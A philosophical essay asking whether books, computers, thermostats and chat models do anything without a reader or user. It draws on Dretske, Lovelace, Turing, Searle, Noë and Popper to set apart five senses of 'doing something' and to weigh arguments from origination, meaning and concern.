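# Whether a book or a computer can do anything without a reader or a user

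## What the claim says and what it can mean to do something

Books, clocks and computers are artefacts, things that people make for a use. Many people hold that artefacts do nothing by themselves. On this view, a book lies on its shelf until a reader opens it and a computer sits idle until a user runs something on it, whereas human beings act of their own accord. Whether this contrast holds is a question in the philosophy of action, which asks how the things an agent does differ from the things that merely happen to it or in it. The question is older than present-day AI. *Action and Agent*, a 1965 article in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, records the blunt version of the view, that material objects "do not do anything". Language models, trained programs that compute the probabilities of the next piece of text, have made the question more pressing because they answer in sentences and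 because engineers and users now routinely describe them as agents.

The everyday claim is easier to examine as an argument with three premises.

1. An artefact produces effects only when something outside it sets it going.
2. A thing that something outside sets going does not itself act. It passes on the act of whoever set it going.
3. Human beings set themselves going.

The conclusion is that people do things themselves and artefacts do not. The premises are the outside-start premise, the relay premise and the self-start premise.

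The outside-start and relay premises together imply the half of the conclusion about artefacts. The half about people needs a further assumption, that whatever sets itself going thereby acts, because the self-start premise only exempts people from the relay premise. Most people who draw the contrast would grant that assumption without noticing it. The exemption is still needed, because without it the relay premise would apply to people too, and the argument would prove that nobody does anything.

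A critic can reject any one of the premises and accept the others. Some machines seem to start on their own, which counts against the outside-start premise. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that sets off from time to time to check the dust on the floor and turns itself on or off as the dust level varies. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, a philosophical dissertation, offers an account of self-moving agents that covers robots as well as human beings. A critic of the relay premise may grant that every machine needs a start but deny that this makes the act any less the machine's own. An employee who acts on behalf of an employer still acts. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, similarly says that machines can act even if their agency is parasitic on ours. Those who reject the self-start premise hold that hunger, a ringing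 telephone or an upbringing also starts people acting. Others accept the conclusion about artefacts but draw the line between living and lifeless things, which groups frogs with people.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "do". The 2007 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* opens with a person whose head moves. She may or may not have moved it. If she did, she may have moved it directly or by doing something else, and she may or may not have meant to. For books and computers, it helps to separate five senses of "do": having an effect, running through internal steps, behaving from an internal cause, acting for a goal, and determining oneself.

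### Having an effect

In the broadest sense, a thing does something whenever it makes a difference to something else. Agency in this sense is virtually everywhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, though philosophers usually reserve the word for intentional action. Alvarez and Hyman (1998) defend the broad use in *Agents and their Actions*. They define acting as exercising a causal power, that is, causing an event, so intentional action is one kind of action among others. When the sun melts a piece of chocolate, for example, the sun is the agent, the melting is the result of its action, and the stain the chocolate leaves on the tablecloth is a consequence.

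Their main opponent is Richard Taylor, whose *Action and Purpose* (1966) is close to the relay and self-start premises. Taylor held that the word "agent" traditionally covered self-movers, meaning animals, human beings and God, while lifeless matter was only a "patient", something that other things act upon. He added that nobody can sensibly describe the dissolving of a piece of zinc as "up to" the acid around it. Alvarez and Hyman cite Thomas Reid's 1788 statement of the underlying thought: "Power to produce any effect implies power not to produce it."

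Alvarez and Hyman reply that "agent" and "patient" name roles in a particular transaction. A boxer is an agent when he lands a punch and a patient when he takes one. Lifeless things look purely passive if the examples are sticks and stones, but much less so if they are acid, radium, a volcano or the sun. Every transaction depends partly on the natures of the things involved and partly on their circumstances, and a philosopher can make lifeless things look passive by considering only their circumstances. Acid cannot choose whether to use its power to dissolve zinc, but it does not follow that it has no such power. The man who drops the zinc into the acid and the acid that dissolves it are different kinds of agent, and each causes an event.

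The zinc example bears directly on the relay premise. The man's hand starts the process, but what happens next depends on what is in the beaker. If it had held plain water, the zinc would only have got wet. So a thing can still contribute to what happens when something outside it sets it off. Alvarez and Hyman go further. They argue that even if lifeless things always need something to make them act and people do not, it follows only that the two sorts of action need different sorts of explanation.

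Defenders of the everyday claim can concede all this. A book that props a door open does so by its weight, as a brick would. (The case is marginal even on Alvarez and Hyman's definition, since a door staying open is hardly an event.) Someone who says that a book does nothing without a reader is thinking of the book's words and what they mean.

### Running, behaving and two kinds of cause

To do something can mean to run through internal steps, as a wound clock does and a doorstop does not. The clock's spring drives a train of wheels through a fixed order of positions, each of which brings about the next, and the clock strikes three whether or not anyone is in the room. Such a machine is automatic, meaning that it runs without a person's help once someone has started it. A computer executing a program is also automatic, but a closed book is not, because no part of it moves any other.

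Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) contains a different notion, which Lockery and Stich (1989) set out in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. For Dretske, behaviour is a process in which some internal state of a thing causes a movement. A rat behaves when it presses a lever with its paw. If an experimenter pushes the paw down, the movement is not part of the rat's behaviour, even though the paw may travel the same path, because the cause is outside the rat. Dretske applied the idea to plants and machines as well as animals, according to *The Nature of Consciousness*, an online survey of theories of mind. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, is a little more reserved and says that one might "generously" call it behaviour when a thermostat turns on a heater.

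Running and behaving usually go together. The clock, for example, runs and also moves its hands from an internal cause. But a computer can run through a calculation with its screen dark, moving nothing outside itself, and a motion-sensitive light switch behaves with hardly any internal steps.

An internal cause has causes of its own, and the outside-start premise depends on a distinction Dretske drew between two kinds. A triggering cause is the event that makes a process happen now. A structuring cause is whatever made the system such that this trigger has this effect. In Ludwig's house, the thermostat turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause is the work of the person who connected the thermostat to the heater rather than to the washing machine. Lockery and Stich imagine a garage door that opens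 by itself on a warm day. Warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the motor runs. This explains how the door opens but not why anyone wired a thermostat to it, which might have been to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, used the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the programming are its structuring causes.

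"Sets it going" can refer to either kind of cause. If it means the triggering cause, the outside-start premise is true of Ludwig's thermostat, but the trigger is cold air, which has performed no act for the thermostat to pass on. If it means the structuring cause, a person is involved, but that person may have done the wiring ten years ago and set nothing going this morning. The relay premise is most persuasive when the trigger is someone's deliberate act, such as a key press, and much less so when the trigger is the weather and the only person involved left long ago.

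The distinction between triggering and structuring causes also doesn't divide people from artefacts. Ludwig points out that the thermostat's structuring cause was once a triggering cause, because it triggered the thermostat's connection to the heater, so a cause counts as structuring only relative to some later effect. Animals have structuring causes too. Dretske's model case is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. An internal state that indicates the light gradually comes to control the paw because of what it indicates. Lockery and Stich note that learning did the structuring in the rat, whereas an engineer's beliefs and goals did it in the thermostat. In a laboratory, though, somebody also arranged the light and the food.

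Dretske also hoped to use the distinction to show how a person's reasons can explain behaviour that nerves and muscles already seem to explain. He proposed that reasons work as structuring causes laid down by learning. Ludwig thinks the proposal fails. Suppose someone came into existence five minutes ago. Others would still explain what that person does by citing beliefs and wants, even though the person has no history of learning. Beliefs also have no fixed effect on behaviour. A man who believes that he has been insulted may hit back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on his temper and on what else he believes. The five-minute example relies on intuition, and Ludwig does not rest the case on it. If the intuition is sound, though, a system's history does not settle whether it now acts for reasons, and the fact that people built a machine is not enough to show that it does not act. Ludwig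 objects only to Dretske's use of the distinction between the two kinds of cause, so the distinction itself still stands.

### Acting for a goal and determining oneself

Something can move from an internal cause without moving for the sake of anything. *The Things We Do*, a book on the explanation of behaviour, retells William James's test for the difference. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, and if a card is in the way they stick to the card. Romeo heads just as directly for Juliet, but if a wall is in the way he looks for a way round it. On this test, a thing acts for a goal when it reaches the same end by different means as the obstacles change.

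The test is hard to apply to thermostats. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett illustrates the pattern of belief and desire with a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will warm it, and closes the switch (the quotation marks are Bennett's). He considers the objection that a single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing to a description of the metal strip. If someone opens a window, the heater stays on longer, which resembles persistence, but the thermostat has no second method to use.

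Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about what different behaviours are worth, deciding between them, planning, learning from the gap between expectation and outcome, and doing all of this without outside control. A light switch that responds to motion has very little agency. A sponge larva has more, because it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor. A robotic vacuum cleaner also has more than the switch. A grain of sand in the same current as the larva might follow the same path, but it would still be a fundamentally different case. The scale suits the evidence about simple systems better than a sharp line would, though anyone who asks whether the vacuum cleaner "really" acts will get only an answer in degrees.

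The most demanding sense of doing something is self-determination, which means being the source of one's own actions in the way that human beings claim to be. Chai and Railton, in a paper updated in July 2026, observe that people still specify most of the end goals of AI systems. A passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and the car works out the route. Human beings revise their ends as well as their means. A human taxi driver also takes the destination from the passenger, but can refuse the fare or give up driving taxis. Alvarez and Hyman likewise distinguish people from acid by people's ability to choose whether to use a power, and to choose for a reason. Theories of self-determination disagree about what such choosing consists of.

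### Whether it is only a manner of speaking

Some sceptics would say that this sorting is unnecessary. As Wong reports them, they regard talk of AI "doing things" as a mere manner of speaking, like saying that volcanoes destroy villages or that detergent cleans stains. Alvarez and Hyman could accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, since on their view the volcano literally does destroy the village. The sceptics still have a point, because a machine that does things only as detergent does them has no purposes, and we learn little about it from hearing that it acts.

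Wong finds both the dismissal and the opposing view too casual. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, defines its subject as the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions, and assumes that artificial systems are such agents. Wong separates two problems that both camps treat as one. The problem of action is which parts of a system's behaviour are its own doing and which merely happen to it, as when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes someone's hand rise. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have concentrated on the problem of action because their examples were healthy adults, whose ability to act nobody doubted. For a machine, the problem of agenthood comes first, and the sceptics who talk of volcanoes have answered it without giving a reason.

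Wong would judge whether a system is an agent by looking at both how it behaves and how it is built. Behaviour alone misleads, since people readily see agency even in simple shapes moving on a screen, and a test of architecture alone favours whatever resembles us. Wong took ChatGPT's training by reward as some evidence that it has goals, and took poor results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test abstraction, as evidence against agency. Later models have done much better on the original version of ARC than the ones Wong discusses, which considerably weakens that ground for doubt. Wong's other ground was that researchers do not understand how the architecture of such models produces their abilities, and that gap in understanding remains even when a model scores highly.

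### Six cases

The table shows how each of the five senses of "doing something" applies to six cases. The scheduled backup is a program that copies files at a set hour. Its purpose is derived, meaning that it has one only because people gave it one. The chat model is a language model that replies to typed messages.

| Case | Has an effect | Runs through internal steps | Behaves from an internal cause | Acts for a goal | Determines itself |
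|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelved book | Yes: weighs on the shelf | No | No | No | No |
| Wound music box | Yes: sounds, once the lid opens | Once the lid opens | Once the lid opens | No: derived purpose only | No |
| Thermostat | Yes: switches the heater | Barely: a strip bends | Yes | Doubtful: holds a temperature by one means | No |
| Scheduled backup | Yes: copies files | At the set hour | At the set hour | Weakly, if it retries after a failure | No |
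| Chat model | Yes: puts text on a screen | While answering | While answering | Disputed | Disputed; people set most of its goals |
| Sleeping person | Yes: warms the bed | Yes: heartbeat, digestion | Yes: breathes, turns over | Not until waking | Not until waking |

Books and computers behave differently in use, though everyday speech groups them together. A computer carries out the steps of a scheduled backup itself, but an open book just lies there while the reader's eyes and mind do the reading. Reading a book is therefore a poor example of setting something going.

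The backup also raises the question of what counts as "outside". Its timer is inside the computer but outside the backup program. The program therefore needs a prompt, in the wide sense of anything that sets a system going from outside, such as a typed request, a key press or a timer signal, but the computer as a whole does not need one that night.

The sleeping person does no better than the thermostat in the last two columns, but nobody concludes that people cannot act. People count as agents because of what they can do when awake, so a fair comparison has to consider what a machine can do when running as well as what it does when idle. Suppose an alarm clock wakes the sleeper, who gets up and writes a letter. There might have been no letter without this outside trigger, but neither the clock nor the person who set it wrote the letter. A defender of the relay premise can answer that the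 alarm determined only the waking, whereas a music box's lid and cylinder together determine every note. That answer limits the premise to things whose trigger and structure together determine what they do, and some philosophers would say this is also true of the letter-writer.

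## The view that books and computers act only through people

People who say that artefacts do nothing by themselves have at least three different reasons. One is that books and computers cannot start anything. Another is that marks on paper and voltages in a circuit mean something only to people, so only people read and calculate. A third is that nothing matters to an artefact, and a thing must have a stake in the outcome to act.

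The scheduled backup shows that these reasons are independent, so refuting the argument about starting does not refute the arguments about meaning and caring. The argument about starting applies to the backup only because a timer starts it and someone set that timer months ago. The files it copies are still photographs only to people who can look at them. If the disk fails halfway through, only the owner loses anything.

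### Books and their readers

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC, Socrates compares writing with painting. Painted figures look alive but stay silent when someone questions them. Written words seem to come from something with understanding, but when a reader asks what they mean, the text "continues to signify just that very same thing forever". Socrates adds that a text reaches both people who understand it and people who have no business with it, and cannot adapt to either. It also cannot defend itself against unfair attacks and needs its "father", the author, to help.

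Socrates accepts that a text means something, but objects that it means the same thing every time. A speaker can find other words when a listener looks puzzled, and can answer a new objection. Socrates concludes that writing only reminds people of what they already know. This is surely too strong, since a patient student can learn geometry from Euclid without a teacher. But the student does all the working out, and rereading a confusing step in a proof gives no new explanation of it.

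This argument does not apply well to computers. A user who asks a chat model what it meant gets a new sentence, so the model passes the test that the painting failed. Socrates would probably not be satisfied, because in the same conversation he contrasts writing with the living speech of someone who knows the subject and can defend what they say. He requires the speaker to have knowledge, and giving new answers does not meet that requirement.

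Jean-Paul Sartre went further in *What Is Literature?* (1947). He compared the literary work to a spinning top, which exists only in movement. Reading supplies the movement, and without it there are only black marks on paper. He argued that these marks do not contain what makes up a novel. When a reader of *Crime and Punishment* hates the magistrate who questions Raskolnikov, the hatred is the reader's own, lent to the character. Sartre thought that even the author could not take the reader's place. A shoemaker can wear the shoes he has made, but a writer rereading a page already knows what comes next, and so cannot wait or guess as a reader does.

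Sartre described reading as a creation that the author directs, so he did not think that readers make novels up. Nobody can get *Anna Karenina* out of a copy of *Crime and Punishment*, so the arrangement of the marks makes a difference to what happens, much as the contents of the beaker made a difference to the zinc. Unlike the acid, though, the marks do nothing themselves. For books, then, the view is about as strong as it could be as a claim about acting.

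The view is weaker as a claim about existence. If a literary work exists only while someone is reading it, a novel with a single reader stops existing whenever that reader stops reading. Sartre could reply that a symphony doesn't exist between performances either, though many people would say that it does. Karl Popper held that a book has its content even if nobody ever reads it. Sartre's and Popper's positions are both compatible with the claim that books do nothing by themselves, because a book can have content without doing anything.

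### Whether a machine can originate anything

The best-known argument of this kind about computers dates from 1843, before computers existed. It appears in Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, Ada Lovelace's English translation of an article by the military engineer Luigi Menabrea, to which she added long notes. Babbage designed the Analytical Engine as a general-purpose mechanical computer but never built it. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

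Lovelace wrote that the engine could follow analysis, meaning that it could carry a mathematical procedure through to its result, but that it had no power of anticipating analytical truths. Its job was to help people use what they already knew. She also expected it to influence science indirectly, because mathematicians would have to rearrange their formulas to suit the machine and would themselves arrive at new ideas about their subjects in the process.

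Lovelace's objection is that every step the engine takes goes back to an order that some person knew how to give. It concerns the structuring cause of the engine's behavior (why the engine is set up to take those steps), not the triggering cause (what starts it). The objection would apply equally to an engine that started itself.

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described one particular machine and had not ruled out a machine that could think for itself. He then considered the claim that a machine never does anything really new, and asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching or come from following well-known principles.

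Turing also considered the claim that machines never surprise anyone. He wrote that they often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. An opponent might reply that the surprise comes from a creative act in Turing's own mind, so the machine deserves no credit. Turing answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes the same mental act. He suspected that the original claim rested on the false assumption that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

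Surprise is weak evidence of origination, since dice surprise people too and nobody thinks they originate anything. Turing's remark about consequences is a better argument because it bears on Lovelace's own wording. A person can know how to order each step of a calculation without knowing the result. Note G sets out how the engine would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, which are laborious to work out by hand, and there would be little point in such a machine if the person giving the orders already knew the answers. The remark about teaching is better still because it applies the objection to people. A defender of the everyday view who says the engine cannot originate anything because its orders come from outside has to explain why a mathematician can, despite having been taught by others.

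Turing returned to Lovelace near the end of the paper with two comparisons. Someone might say that a person can "inject" an idea into a machine, which responds for a while and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Or the machine might resemble an atomic pile, the term then used for a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away, because too few of the neutrons released release others. In a pile above the critical size, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were below critical size, so that an idea put to them produced on average less than one idea in reply. In the few above it, one idea could give rise to a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a machine of that kind.

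Suppose that each idea leads on average to *k* further ideas. One idea from outside then leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … ideas in total, counting itself. When *k* is less than 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *k*), which is two if *k* is 0.5 and ten if *k* is 0.9. When *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit. A small difference in how a system responds to its own ideas can therefore determine whether the effects of an outside idea soon die away or continue.

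If thinking is like a chain reaction, little follows from the fact that the first idea comes from outside, because whoever supplies it does not supply the later ones. (A real atomic pile does not even need a neutron from outside, because uranium atoms occasionally split on their own.) But a chain reaction has no thoughts, and a program can print whole numbers forever without having an idea, so continuing for a long time does not show that something originates anything.

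Turing's more useful suggestion was to build a machine that learns. He imagined a simple "child" program that a teacher would train, partly by reward and punishment, and he expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside it. Lovelace's sentence does not fit such a machine, because although people would have ordered the training, nobody would have known how to give the orders that the trained machine ended up following.

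### Whether the symbols mean anything to the machine

If John Searle is right about what computing is, even a machine as fertile as Turing hoped for would compute nothing by itself. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, attacks the theory that the brain is a computer, but his argument also applies to ordinary computers. The standard definition of computation, which comes from Turing, involves rewriting 0s and 1s according to rules. A home computer contains no actual 0s or 1s, only physical states that people treat as 0s and 1s. In an example Searle takes from the philosopher Ned Block, engineers let 4 volts stand for one digit and 7 volts for the other. They could have used other voltages, and Block adds that they could have built the same logic gates out of cats, mice and cheese.

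Many kinds of device can be made of either brass or steel, and no one doubts that they are real. Searle argues that computers differ from devices such as carburettors. A carburettor is defined by the physical effect it produces, so it can be made only from materials that can produce that effect. On his account, a computer is anything that someone can interpret as manipulating symbols, and being a symbol is not a physical property like mass.

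In a paper on Searle's argument, Preston separates two conclusions that Searle drew. The more notorious is that everything computes. Searle argued that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time, so under some description the wall is running WordStar. He conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, for example by requiring the right causal relations between a program's states. The conclusion he cared about was that computation exists only relative to an observer who assigns the interpretation. People might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but those objects would function as chairs only if somebody used or regarded them as chairs.

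A computer might multiply six by eight by repeated addition, and add by changing one binary digit at a time. Defenders of computational theories of mind sometimes admit that the multiplication is only a way of describing what happens, but hold that the changing of digits is real. Searle replied that the digits depend on interpretation just as the multiplication does. On his view, it is unclear who would do the interpreting in a brain. The user does it for an ordinary computer, and without someone in that role there is "no computation, just an electronic circuit".

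Searle accepted that people explain what computers do by citing programs. He compared this to saying that a book opens with a remark about happy families because it is Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* and not Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. He thought the explanation was a good one, but that it depended on what a person intended and that the circuit contributed only its physics.

Searle explicitly concedes that the hardware causes the machine to go through its processes, so his argument does not challenge the claim that a computer runs in the sense that a clock runs. He also grants that some physical systems are much better suited to computational use than others. Nobody can write a letter by running WordStar on a wall, because finding the program among the wall's molecules would require already knowing each step it was going to take. A laptop user does not need to know this. The user decides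 that a certain voltage counts as a 1, but can only discover, not decide, whether the voltages then change in the order a sum requires. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, answers Searle's arguments at length and resists the idea that a machine's symbols are less than fully real. Even if Searle is right about the word "symbol", what makes a calculator worth buying does not seem to depend on an observer.

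Fred Dretske reached a similar conclusion in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986) by separating the actions that agents perform with instruments from the operations that the instruments themselves perform. People do arithmetic with computers, but the computers do not do arithmetic themselves, because they manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. Dretske argued that the symbols would carry information in the true sense only if they were relevant to whatever is manipulating them. His address *Machines and the mental* (1985) sets the same condition, which depends on what the symbols mean to the system rather than to its users. A child who copies a sum from the blackboard in a script she cannot read has not added anything, even if she forms every figure correctly.

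A machine might meet Dretske's condition. His lever-pressing rat met it by learning, and no outside observer had to interpret the internal state that came to control its paw. A calculator fails it because its designers arranged everything in advance and it has learned nothing. The argument therefore depends on how a machine came to be as it is. It rules out calculators but leaves open machines whose own learning has given their internal states a role. Wong's point that reward played a part in training ChatGPT is relevant to Dretske's argument in a way that it could never be to Searle's.

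Others think that even an ordinary program may have some meaning. The dispute grew out of Searle's earlier "Chinese room", an imaginary case in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Margaret Boden replied in 1988 that programs are more than patterns of symbols because they make machines do things, which gives them a "toehold in semantics". Jerry Fodor argued that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs about it, though he admitted that nobody knew which connections those were. Searle answered that adding a camera would only give the man more digits to process, and that he still would not know what they stood for.

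Unlike Fodor, Rapaport (1988) argued in *Syntactic semantics* that the kind of meaning needed to understand language is itself a matter of manipulating symbols, so computers can have it. Fodor's reply seems safer because it requires some connection between the symbols and the things they are about. But until someone specifies which connections are sufficient, his reply does little to answer the question, though it does show that Searle has not settled it.

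### Whether anything matters to the machine

In *Language and Human Behavior*, the linguist Derek Bickerton says that animals and people solve their own problems, whereas a computer's problems are always somebody else's. Nothing is a problem for his computer, he says, because it does not interact with the world and "just sits there and waits" for him to give it a problem. Saint-Andre (2023) quotes this passage in *The Primacy of the Prompt*. He writes that no language model walks into his office to talk about something that has been bothering it, and he takes Bickerton's point to be the reason that systems like ChatGPT have a prompt.

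Waiting for a user is different, however, from having no problems of one's own. A waiter stands by until a customer calls, but still has problems of their own. A computer that controls a power station's cooling pumps may run for years without waiting for anybody, yet an overheated reactor is a problem for the staff and the neighbours, not for the computer. Running a language model on a timer instead of typed requests would remove the waiting, but would not by itself give the model problems of its own.

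Bickerton's reason, that the machine doesn't interact with the world, is also doubtful. A robotic vacuum cleaner interacts with the world and can run out of charge before it finds its dock. If that is still not a problem for the vacuum cleaner, lack of interaction cannot be the explanation. A better explanation might be that the machine loses nothing by stopping, whereas an animal that finds no food dies. The philosopher Hans Jonas based a theory of living things on that difference.

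Even with this repair, the argument does not show that computers do nothing. Bickerton himself speaks of "the problems computers solve". An accountant who works out a client's tax is dealing with the client's problem and may not care how it comes out, but the accountant has still done the work. Defenders can say that this work counts as an action because the accountant cares about something, such as the fee. If so, having some concern is enough to make someone an agent, even if the concern is not about the task.

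The philosopher Alva Noë gives the fullest recent statement of this position in *Rage against the machine* (2024), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*. The essay begins, "Computers don't actually do anything." Noë says they do not write, play or even compute. He argues that any intelligence associated with a pencil, a map or a calculator belongs to the people who invented it and those who use it, and he sees no reason to treat digital machines differently.

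Noë bases his argument on what people do. Something is always bothering them, he says, and this gives them goals and tasks. His main example is learning the piano. The instrument, with its roughly 12,000 parts, fixes which notes are available and requires certain hand movements and posture. A person who only met those requirements would be a player piano. People find the instrument hard, resist it and make music out of the difficulty. Speakers do something similar in conversation. They constantly ask each other what they mean, object to a choice of words and try again, and in doing so they change the language. Computers, Noë says, have no concerns of their own. They make moves in games that people have set up, and they don't invent new ones.

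He accepts that no one creates from nothing and that everyone recycles what others have made, citing R. G. Collingwood's observation that painters do not invent painting. Turing's remark about the seed planted by teaching is therefore not an objection to his view, since he never claimed that people start from themselves alone. On his view, people differ from machines because they resist what they are given.

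Resistance is a demanding standard for doing something, because much of what people do in a day, such as locking the front door or typing a familiar password, involves no visible struggle. It would be odd to say that they had not done these things. Noë answers that criticism is always possible for a person, even when it does not occur. This is plausible for adults but harder to apply to simple animals, and it moves the argument from what someone is doing to what else they could have done. Noë's own example of a player piano is also evidence against his opening sentence, because the piano plays the tune without struggling with anything.

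### Whether "compute" names a physical process

Most engineers would find Noë's remark that computers do not even compute the strangest in the essay. They could define computing as a physical process, for example by saying that a device adds if people can read its key presses and display as numerals and it is built so that the display shows the sum of whichever numbers someone enters. By this definition, an adding machine in a locked room adds whenever a mechanical arm presses its keys. If "compute" means this, Noë is wrong and would have to claim only that computers compute without thinking.

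One of his possible answers is that the definition is too broad. Clinical Philosophy's *do computers compute?* (2022), a blog post, asks whether moving planets and the sap in a tree are calculating too, since mathematics can represent what they do. The obvious fix is to require that a calculator be usable for many different calculations. But "usable" brings the user back into the definition, which is what Noë and Searle wanted. An engineer might prefer to accept that planets compute their orbits, though computation would then be nearly as common as motion.

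Another answer uses a puzzle of Saul Kripke's, which Conscience and Consciousness' *Can Calculators Add?* (2021) applies to machines. People would naturally say that a calculator limited to numbers below 100 adds, but everything it can do also fits "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 100 and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing about the calculator's behaviour, then, makes it an adding machine rather than a "quadding" machine. It counts as adding because its users want sums. This answer is difficult for Noë to use because Kripke devised the puzzle for people. Nobody has added more than a finite number of pairs of numbers, so the same question arises about what makes it true that they were adding.

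The answer closest to Noë's text concerns the word "computation". He points out that Turing replaced the familiar idea of computation, which people know from doing long division, with a precise mathematical one, and that whether the new idea captures what people meant before cannot be decided mathematically. In the familiar sense, computing is something a person can get wrong. When a faulty calculator displays 7 for 3 + 3, its circuits still obey the laws of physics. The 7 is a mistake only by the standard of someone who wanted the sum. If a standard of correctness is part of computing, the machine needs someone to supply it.

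Larry Hauser's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* (1993) warns how much such standards exclude. Hauser starts from two claims that he thinks hardly anyone would dispute, that his pocket calculator calculates and that calculating is thinking. Together they imply that the calculator thinks, which almost everyone denies. He considers the ways to avoid this conclusion and finds most of them inadequate. Some set a standard that people's own calculating would fail. Others, such as requiring autonomy or self-consciousness, set a standard that nobody could check in anyone but themselves. A bored clerk who does long division by rote all afternoon poses the same sort of problem for Noë, unless the mere possibility that the clerk will throw down the pen is enough to meet the standard. Commenting on Hauser, William Rapaport suggested that calculators think in a weak and unexciting sense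 but not in a strong one.

The word "compute" also has two senses. A clerk who computes has a standard to meet and can notice a mistake, and Noë has a reasonable case that a calculator does not compute in that sense. It does compute in the engineer's sense, whatever its users care about. Neither sense is enough to support his broader claim that computers do not do anything. If a scheduled backup overwrites the only good copy of a file overnight, the file is lost before anyone has interpreted the computer's voltages, although who should answer for the loss is a separate question.

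## The view that a book's content does not depend on a reader

A computer can destroy a file while nobody is watching. A closed book does nothing comparable, but it may still contain something that no reader put there. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) argued against the feeling, similar to Sartre's, that "a book is nothing without a reader".

Popper divided what exists into three "worlds": physical objects, states of mind, and what he called the objective contents of thought, such as theories, problems, arguments and whatever is in books and libraries. He called this third kind of content "knowledge without a knower". A copy of Euclid belongs to the first world, and a student's grasp of one of its proofs belongs to the second. The proof itself belongs to the third, and it is valid or invalid whatever the student makes of it. Two theories can also contradict each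 other before anyone has noticed.

### The unread table of logarithms

Most of Popper's opponents accepted that books and theories exist but held that they merely express one person's state of mind and serve to produce a similar state in someone else. Popper answered with the example of a series of books of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints, perhaps to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books, but they are too cumbersome to use, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. No one ever had such a figure in mind, so it expresses no one's state of mind, but it is still either correct or incorrect.

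According to Popper, such a thing is a book because somebody could in principle understand it, even if nobody ever does. He conceded no other dependence on a reader. He compared the book to a bird's nest, which is a nest even if no bird ever lives in it. He also imagined that humanity dies out and that a later civilisation, on earth or from elsewhere, finds the tables and deciphers them. In that case, the tables would have been books even before they were deciphered.

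"Capable in principle" could be too generous a condition. If Searle could find a word processor in his wall, a sufficiently ingenious decipherer might find logarithms in the cracks of the plaster. But finding content is different from inventing it. In a table of logarithms to base 10, the entries for 2 (0.30103) and 3 (0.47712) add up to the entry for 6 (0.77815), because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Decipherers who found the same relation among thousands of entries would have good reason to think it was there before they came. To get the same result from the plaster, they would have to work out the logarithms first and then choose cracks to match. A novel in a lost language has no check as neat as this, so Popper's example of a table of logarithms is the easiest case for his view.

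Popper called the third world "largely autonomous". He meant that its makers do not control what is true in it, not that it has goals of its own. In his view, people invented the sequence of whole numbers, but they did not decide which of them are prime, and they had to discover that primes exist.

### The destroyed machines and the surviving libraries

Popper supported the independence of the third world with two thought experiments. In the first, a catastrophe destroys all machines and tools, and people lose everything they had learned about making and using them. Libraries and people's capacity to learn from books survive. Popper expected civilisation to recover after much suffering. In the second, the catastrophe destroys the libraries too, so the capacity to learn from books is useless. He expected that civilisation would not return for many millennia.

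The two stories differ only in the libraries, so the libraries must account for the difference in outcome. It is less clear that this requires a third world. Popper's opponents could say that the surviving books are physical objects with the power to produce thoughts in trained readers, and they would predict the same recovery. But they also have to account for the years just after the catastrophe, when nobody alive knows how to build a lathe and the instructions are in a library. If they say that the knowledge survives as the power of those pages to inform a reader, they come very close to Popper's account of what makes something a book. They would still disagree with him about whether that power belongs in a separate world, but this matters little to the question of what books do.

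A third case, which Popper did not consider, is more useful for that question. Suppose the libraries survive, but people can no longer learn from them because they can neither read nor work out how to. Recovery would presumably be as slow as if the libraries had burned. Popper's two cases make the books look decisive because they vary the books and keep the readers' capacity constant. Varying the readers and keeping the books constant would make the readers look decisive instead.

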